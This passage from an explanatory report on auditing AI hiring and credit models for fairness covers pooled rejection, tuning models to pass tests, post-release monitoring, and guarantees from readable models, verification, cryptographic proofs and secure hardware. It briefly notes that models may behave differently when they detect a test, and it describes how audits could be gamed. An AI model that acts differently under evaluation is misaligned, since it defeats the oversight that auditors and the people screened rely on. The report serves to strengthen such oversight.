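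A different problem arises when many employers use the same vendor. In the pymetrics data, 10% of the people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful calculation from the positions' actual rejection rates and found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. They also analysed an earlier experiment in which 83,000 fictitious applications were sent to 108 large US firms, and found that total rejection occurred at about the rate expected from independent decisions.

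This is partly because pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could affect their applications to several employers. The researchers could not tell whether the people rejected everywhere they applied would have done the jobs well. Still, an evaluator who tests one model for one employer cannot detect this pattern of repeated rejection.

### Tuning to the test and choosing the measure

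A developer can also pass a test by fitting the model to it, even in good faith. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 2,000 people from each group, and every version has a true impact ratio of 0.75. Each version has about a 4% chance of measuring 0.8 or more and passing. If the measurement errors were independent, the company would have about a 54% chance of finding at least one version that passes, and that version's ratio would probably fall back to around 0.75 with new applicants. In practice, versions tested on the same people have similar errors, so the risk is smaller but still present.

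According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics used the same bias group to search for a fair set of features and to check the finished model. The usual safeguard is to run the final test on people who played no part in the search. Reusing the group may have contributed to the later results, although nobody has shown that it did.

Dishonest developers can also add or drop groups, or switch measures, until a result looks good. According to *Fairness Hacking*, the methods scientists use against selective reporting help against adding or dropping groups, but defences against switching measures are much less developed. Fixing the measure in advance prevents switching, but developers then know exactly which number to improve.

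Models themselves may also behave differently when they can detect a test, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn.

### Testing again after release

Evaluators can fairly reply that they never claimed a test was proof. Crash tests do not show that a car is safe on every road, but they still help buyers, and investigators follow up on accidents. A failed test can also disprove a claim. If changing only a name reverses even one decision, the model does not ignore names.

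The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how likely the test was to find a fault. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious gap. If the test detects such gaps 80% of the time and raises false alarms 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 8%. If the test detects them only 9% of the time, as in *KAISEN*'s calculation for groups of 500, a pass lowers it to 29%, so the employer has learned almost nothing. Evaluators can therefore defend a pass as evidence if they publish what their test could have detected, but that defence gives little support to a report that says only "passed", or to a law that treats one result as current for a year.

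Repeating the test can correct some of these weaknesses, because each round adds cases and reflects the current applicants, model and cut-off. Facchini recommends recording which version produced each response and retesting whenever a provider announces a change or a redirect, which is more sensible than waiting for a yearly test. But retesting only after announcements would not have caught every change in the study, because GPT-4.1 changed under a name that was supposed to refer to a single, unchanging version. Employers that depend on a provider's model could also run a small set of saved test cases every week.

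A monitor has to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. One common method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up how far the measured gap *g* exceeds an allowed level *k*:

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *g*<sub>t</sub> − *k*)

The monitor raises an alarm when *S* reaches a set limit. With an allowed gap of 0.10 and a limit of 0.15, a steady gap of 0.13 triggers the alarm after five months, and a steady gap of 0.18 triggers it after two. A lower limit gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

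*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) simulated this kind of monitoring for 21 combinations of model and dataset, after an adjustment meant to bring each gap below 0.1. The monitor flagged nine almost immediately, because the adjustment had never worked well enough. It took seven or eight steps after conditions began to change to flag five more, and it never flagged the other seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13 but did not stay high long enough to trigger a flag. The researchers chose the size of each deterioration themselves, so these counts do not show how often models go wrong in practice.

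Monitoring only overall accuracy is not enough. Davis and colleagues trained models on surgical patients treated by the US Department of Veterans Affairs in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They tracked the models' performance every quarter until 2023, using a total of 1.7 million cases. They left one set of models unchanged and used a monitor to trigger updates to the other whenever predicted risks drifted from actual outcomes for patients as a whole. The monitor triggered six updates to the readmission model, four to the pneumonia model and two to the mortality model.

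Gaps between Black and White patients or between women and men drifted in both sets. The updates affected overall performance more than they affected the gaps. When a gap was drifting, an update sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gap. Women made up less than 10% of the patients, so the estimates for them are imprecise, and the researchers describe the study as exploratory. The findings are still a good reason to repeat the full fairness test after every update, including one that improves accuracy.

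There is little agreed guidance on how to monitor AI systems after deployment. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, based on three workshops and a review of research, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident tracking. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime, but Facchini notes that the Act sets no notice period for changes to an underlying model that another company controls. Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that the United States has no general requirement for companies to monitor the AI systems they use.

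More testing does not correct wrong labels or supply the missing outcomes for rejected applicants. It also cannot cover every possible input, which would require a proof. Detecting a change can take months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in group B's selection rate from 38% to 32%, an employer needs data on about 990 group B applicants before the change and another 990 after it. At 100 group B applicants a month, collecting the second sample would take almost ten months. If the selection rate fell because the true positive rate dropped from 80% to 60%, the model would reject about 60 qualified people during those months whom it would have selected before the change.

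## What can be guaranteed by design or by proof

Monitoring detects an unfair change only after the model has treated people unfairly. Developers can prevent some faults in advance by restricting the model, its training or the way it turns scores into decisions. They can also prove limits on a finished model's behavior, sometimes to outsiders who never see the model. These methods differ greatly in which cases they cover and what they assume.

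### Models that people can read

A monotone credit model guarantees that a higher income never lowers any applicant's score, even after retraining. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is complete and true. Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use such models for serious decisions instead of trying to explain complicated ones afterwards.

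One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone who reads them can see that they use age and sex, and that they predict an arrest for an 18-year-old man with no record.

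A readable model can still be unfair. Amsterdam's readable model, Smart Check, wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, and the city learned this only by running it on real cases.

Whether readable models are less accurate depends on the data. Rudin claims that the difference in accuracy is often small for tables whose columns mean something, such as income or number of late payments. The results in *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) fit this claim. The paper compared logistic regressions, which are weighted sums converted into probabilities, with small neural networks trained on the same data. When predicting income, the logistic regressions were right in 83.2% of cases and the neural networks in 80.5%. The figures were 76.3% and 75.0% for credit decisions, and 66.0% and 66.6% for reoffending. The comparison was not between the best models of each kind, and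 it left out boosted trees, usually the strongest competitor on tables. No directly readable model does what a language model does with whole CVs or recorded interviews.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro, who defined equalized odds, also proposed a way to enforce it without retraining. The developer keeps the model's scores but chooses a separate cut-off for each group. Each cut-off produces a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and plotting these pairs gives one curve per group. Where the curves cross, the groups have the same pair of rates, so the developer uses the cut-offs that produce it. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) builds on this version of the method.

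The curves may not cross at a useful point. Suppose a cut-off of 70 selects 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified applicants in group A. The scores are less accurate for group B, where the employer has to lower the cut-off to 60 to select 80% of the qualified applicants, which also selects 30% of the unqualified ones. The true positive rates now match, which satisfies equal opportunity. To match the false positive rates as well, the employer has to make the decisions in group A worse. It could apply the cut-off to five in six of group A's applicants, chosen at random, and give each of the others an 80% chance of selection by lottery. Group A's rates would then be 80% and 30%, as in group B, but nobody in group B would be better off.

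The equality is exact only for the data the developer used to set the cut-offs. For later applicants, it holds only within a statistical margin of error that depends on the sample, and only if the labels are correct and the population has not changed. The employer also has to know each applicant's group when making the decision, and US law prohibits different cut-offs by race or sex in hiring.

### Training that can end without a model

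In *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, Thomas and colleagues (2019) put the fairness test inside the training procedure. The user first sets a fairness limit and δ, the acceptable chance of returning a model that exceeds it. For example, the user may require that the selection rates of two groups differ by at most 10 percentage points and set δ to 5%.

The algorithm then splits the data in two. It uses the first part to find a candidate model that is accurate and looks likely to pass. It uses the second part only for the final test, in which it calculates an upper limit on the candidate's true gap. If the second part contains *n* people from each group, Hoeffding's inequality gives

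upper limit = measured gap + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2*n*)

If the upper limit is at most 10 points, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns no model and reports that it found no solution.

Suppose the measured gap is 4 points. With 5,000 people per group, the margin is 4.2 points and the upper limit 8.2, so the user gets the model. With 1,000 per group, the margin is 9.4 points and the upper limit 13.4, so the user gets no model, even though the candidate may be acceptable. The method's main drawback is therefore the amount of data it needs. More refined inequalities need fewer people, but the problem remains for small groups.

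The 5% applies to the procedure, not to any particular model it returns. If every candidate the algorithm could find had a gap above 10 points, it would return a model at most 5% of the time, but every model it returned would be unfair. Trying again weakens the guarantee. Each new candidate tested on the same people can add up to five percentage points to the chance of approving an unfair model, and more if the developer studies the results between tests. The vendor pymetrics also withheld models that failed its test, but it allowed no such margin and reused the same people across tests.

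Reducing the gap can also reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues narrowed it by restricting the models' weights and hiding the inputs on which the groups differed most. In the income data, the gap of a neural network fell from 13.8 points to 0.7, while its accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.7%. In the reoffending data, the gap of a logistic regression fell from 23.2 points to 1.9, but its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 53.4%, barely better than chance. A model that gives everyone the same answer also has no gap, so a fairness guarantee is of little use without a minimum accuracy.

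### Proving limits on a finished model

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that no input in a stated range breaks a rule, such as that changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision. In a common type of neural network, each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. Once the verifier fixes which units output zero, the network reduces to a weighted sum, and a program can check that case exactly. Ten units have at most 1,024 such patterns, but 256 units can have up to about 10⁷⁷, so verifiers have to analyse many patterns together or accept looser limits on the network's output.

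*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies that a network treats similar people similarly, and proves this to outsiders without revealing the network. According to Franzese and colleagues, the method takes about four minutes per answer for a network with 130 parameters, whereas language models have billions.

Zhang and colleagues handle much larger networks by calculating a limit on the gap directly from the weights. The calculation also uses how far apart the groups' averages are on each input and how far individuals stray from those averages. They suggest taking both figures from census statistics, and the limit holds for any population that matches them. For a network with 47 million parameters, the proof took 343 seconds on a laptop.

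But the limits are too loose to guarantee anything. A gap in selection rates cannot exceed 1, and the limits in Zhang and colleagues' accuracy experiments ranged from 1.17 to 2,022. The calculation assumes the worst case at every layer. If each of four layers can at most triple a difference between two inputs, the limit has to allow for an 81-fold increase, even if no real applicant comes close to that. Zhang and colleagues call tight limits an open problem and suggest using theirs as scores for comparing similar models, but the scores do not track the gap consistently. From one of their income networks to another, the gap fell from 9.5 points to 0.7, while the score fell only from 57.0 to 54.8.

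Limits under distribution shift bound how much worse a test result could become when the population changes. If the share of applicants in each group whose features fall in any given set changes by at most ε, each group's selection rate can change by at most ε, and the gap between groups by at most 2ε. The screening model has a gap of 12 points, so if ε is 5 points, the gap can grow to at most 22 points. This limit holds for any model, whatever its size. However, nobody can check today how much next year's applicants will differ, so the employer has to assume a value of ε and monitor whether it still holds.

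For language models, the available limits come from sampling. *Lumos* (2025) is a framework for specifying how to generate random test prompts, and its examples include a specification for counterfactual bias. A tester could combine thousands of job postings and CVs with names from two groups. Since there would be far too many combinations to run, the tester could draw 1,000 random pairs of prompts that differ only in the name. If 8 pairs showed bias, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals for proportions, would put the share of all pairs that show bias between about 0.3% and 1.6% with 95% confidence.

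This interval covers all the prompts that the tester's recipe could generate, but no others. Karvonen and Marks found that a company description increased the measured bias, so a certificate for short prompts may not hold for longer ones. Errors in grading the answers also affect the interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with harmful text instead of bias, reports that ordinary sampling typically gives a lower limit of zero because harmful answers are so rare. Its method raises that limit by steering the model towards harmful text while keeping the calculation valid. This can prove that a fault exists, but an employer that wants reassurance needs a low upper limit.

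### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a calculation on hidden data gave a certain result, without disclosing anything else about the data. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one model without revealing that model. If the company later changes the model, its proofs no longer match the commitment.

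A dishonest company could still test one model and use another, or choose test data on which its model looks fair. Franzese and colleagues designed their system to prevent both. First, the company proves that the model with adjusted cut-offs meets a fairness limit on chosen data. Then, each time the model answers a client, the client sends the auditor a commitment to the question and answer. Finally, the company proves that the gap across all the answers is within the limit, and the auditor checks a random sample of ν answers from each group against the clients' commitments and the approved model. If the company has falsified the gap by ε, the chance of catching it is at least

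1 − (1 − ε/2)<sup>ν</sup>

With 3,800 answers from each group, a company that hides one percentage point has about a one in 190 million chance of escaping detection. For logistic regressions on five datasets, the first proof took 10 to 157 seconds on a laptop, each answer took about a quarter of a second, and the audit took about 83 minutes. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 115 days for a network with 42.5 million parameters. The guarantee assumes that the company, the auditor and the clients do not collude, and that clients give their details truthfully.

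This goes further than New York's bias audits because it covers the decisions that real people received. It is also practical today for the simple models that many lenders use.

Proofs for language models have become much faster, but they mostly establish which model produced a text, not whether the text is fair. A tester could prove a fairness result by proving which model produced each answer in a matched-pair test. A test with 1,000 pairs of CVs, each CV about 500 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of words that language models process), would involve a million tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one proof with zkLLM, an earlier system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 2,000 proofs would take nine days. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters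 in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. If time and cost scale with length, the whole test would take a little over six hours and cost about $16.

Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and are not zero-knowledge, so they suit models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which hides the weights. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, the largest discussed here, at about 111 tokens a second. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. By default, each proof checks only one token, which would be enough for a screener that answers "yes" or "no" but not for a written assessment.

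Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, which can behave differently from the original. In Solberg's tests on one model, the two versions ranked the same next token first at 86.3% of positions. A fairness result proved for one version therefore needs checking on the other, unless the company serves the version it proved. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this a fundamental flaw and instead proves random samples of the calculation that the provider ordinarily runs. But that system has to tolerate some deviation, and at its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass.

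Using secure hardware takes less computation than proving each step. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. In the design from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the auditor loads encrypted test questions into it and the company loads its encrypted model. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. Neither side sees the other's material, so the company can't train its model on the questions. Users can later check that their answers come from the tested model.

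The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. None measured bias between groups, though BBQ could run the same way. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an ordinary graphics processor processed 202 a second at $0.12. The matched-pair test's million tokens would take about six days and cost $58, which is affordable for a yearly audit. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with secure features to reduce the overhead to about five times. Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the model or allow a forged result.

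Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that such proofs move trust instead of removing it. An auditor no longer has to trust the company's word, but must trust the cryptography and the link between the proof and the model in use. A company could prove a result for an approved model and then run a different one. Ruling this out requires a further check on the live service, such as secure hardware or the client commitments that Franzese and colleagues use.

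A proof also does not improve the test. In the earlier example of New York's median rule, a vendor could give a flawless cryptographic proof that the ratio was 0.92, but job seekers would still not learn that the ratio for interviews was 0.33.

### Checks that act during use

A program can also check each decision as the model makes it, and block some. An employer that uses a language model could run every CV under two names from different groups and accept the result only if both versions get the same decision. In the earlier matched-pair example, 60 of 1,000 pairs disagreed, so a person would decide 6% of the cases. Every automatic decision would then be the same under both names. The check doubles the computation and does not cover other signs of group membership, and the person who decides the remaining cases may be biased too.

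A stricter kind of check, sometimes called a shield, limits the difference between groups' selection rates by overruling the model. Suppose 100 people from each group apply every month, and the rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points. After 90 applicants from each group, the model has selected 45 from group A and 26 from group B. To finish within the limit, the shield has to reject at least nine of the last ten applicants in group A and select at least nine of the last ten in group B, whatever their qualifications. The guarantee holds every month, but the burden falls on the people who apply last. A shield that steps in earlier spreads the burden more evenly. In US hiring, either shield would be illegal if it overruled decisions because of an applicant's race.

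A milder check is a monitor that pauses the model, or at least raises an alarm, when the estimated gap becomes too large. The threshold has to account for repeated testing, and the monitor can check error rates only once outcomes are known.

### Whether design beats evaluation

| Method | What it guarantees | Cases covered | Main assumptions | Cost and largest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone model | A higher value of one input never lowers the score | Every input | The other details stay fixed | Little accuracy if the rule fits the facts; standard in lending |
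| Readable model | The explanation is complete and true | Every input | People understand the inputs | Often little accuracy on tables; unsuited to free text |
| Separate cut-offs | Equal error rates | Exact for the calibration data, approximate for the population | Correct labels, known groups, stable population | Some accuracy; any model that gives scores |
| Training with a fairness test | At most a chance of δ of returning a model over the limit | The population sampled | Fresh test data, stable population | Thousands of people per group; may return no model |
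| Formal verification | Similar people get similar results | Every input in a stated range | A sound definition of "similar" | Four minutes per answer for 130 parameters, with proof |
| Limit calculated from the weights | The gap is below a stated number | Any population with the stated averages and ranges | Accurate population statistics | 343 seconds for 47 million parameters, but limits above 1 |
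| Limit under distribution shift | The gap grows by at most 2ε | Any population within ε | The true shift is no larger | Wide limits; any size |
| Sampled limit for language models | The share of biased answers lies in an interval | Prompts from a stated recipe | A reliable grader | Thousands of prompts; any size |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed model produced the stated result | The cases proved | Sound cryptography, same model in use | About 40 to 95 times the running cost for language models; 400.7 billion parameters |
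| Secure hardware | The same | The cases run | A trustworthy manufacturer | About 48 times the usual cost in a prototype; 8 billion parameters |
| Running check | The gap stays within a limit, or an alarm sounds | Decisions in use | Known groups, timely outcomes | Overruled or delayed decisions; any size |

The table supports the argument for building fairness in, that it is better to rule out a fault than to look for it afterwards, but only for a few narrow properties. A monotone model and a verified network rule out a fault for every input in their range. Separate cut-offs, training with a fairness test and the sampled limits depend on samples and, like an ordinary test, can fail when the population changes. The cryptographic and hardware methods guarantee that someone carried out an evaluation correctly, so they can't replace evaluation. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Roadmap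 on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, favour responsible AI "by design", but note that algorithms with theoretical guarantees mainly address a small subset of ethical principles, such as privacy and fairness.

Developers also need evaluation to find out which property to guarantee. Chen and Ye, for example, found the flaw in how a credit model treated late payments only by studying a model that was already monotone. In the health-care case, a monotone and readable model of patients' costs, with a cryptographic proof of every score, would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

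Still, narrow guarantees are worth having. A tester who looks for violations can never be sure of having searched well enough. A rule built into the model removes that doubt, so the tester can look for other faults. Some guarantees are also harder to cheat than tests. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. A model with a built-in rule obeys it whether or not anyone is testing. Franzese and colleagues add that companies have good reasons to withhold their models and clients' data, and that a proof allows an audit without disclosing them.

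Buyers may read too much into the word "proved". A vendor could truthfully advertise a mathematical proof that its model's gap is below 1.17, even though no model's gap can exceed 1. Regulators could require any such claim to state the property proved, the cases covered and the assumptions made, as an ordinary test report should.

Building in monotonicity is an easy choice for a lender, because it has few drawbacks and customers would object to any exception. Cryptographic proofs make most sense where outsiders have reason to distrust a company and cannot access its model. An employer that does not yet know whether its screener's labels measure good work should spend its money on finding out first.
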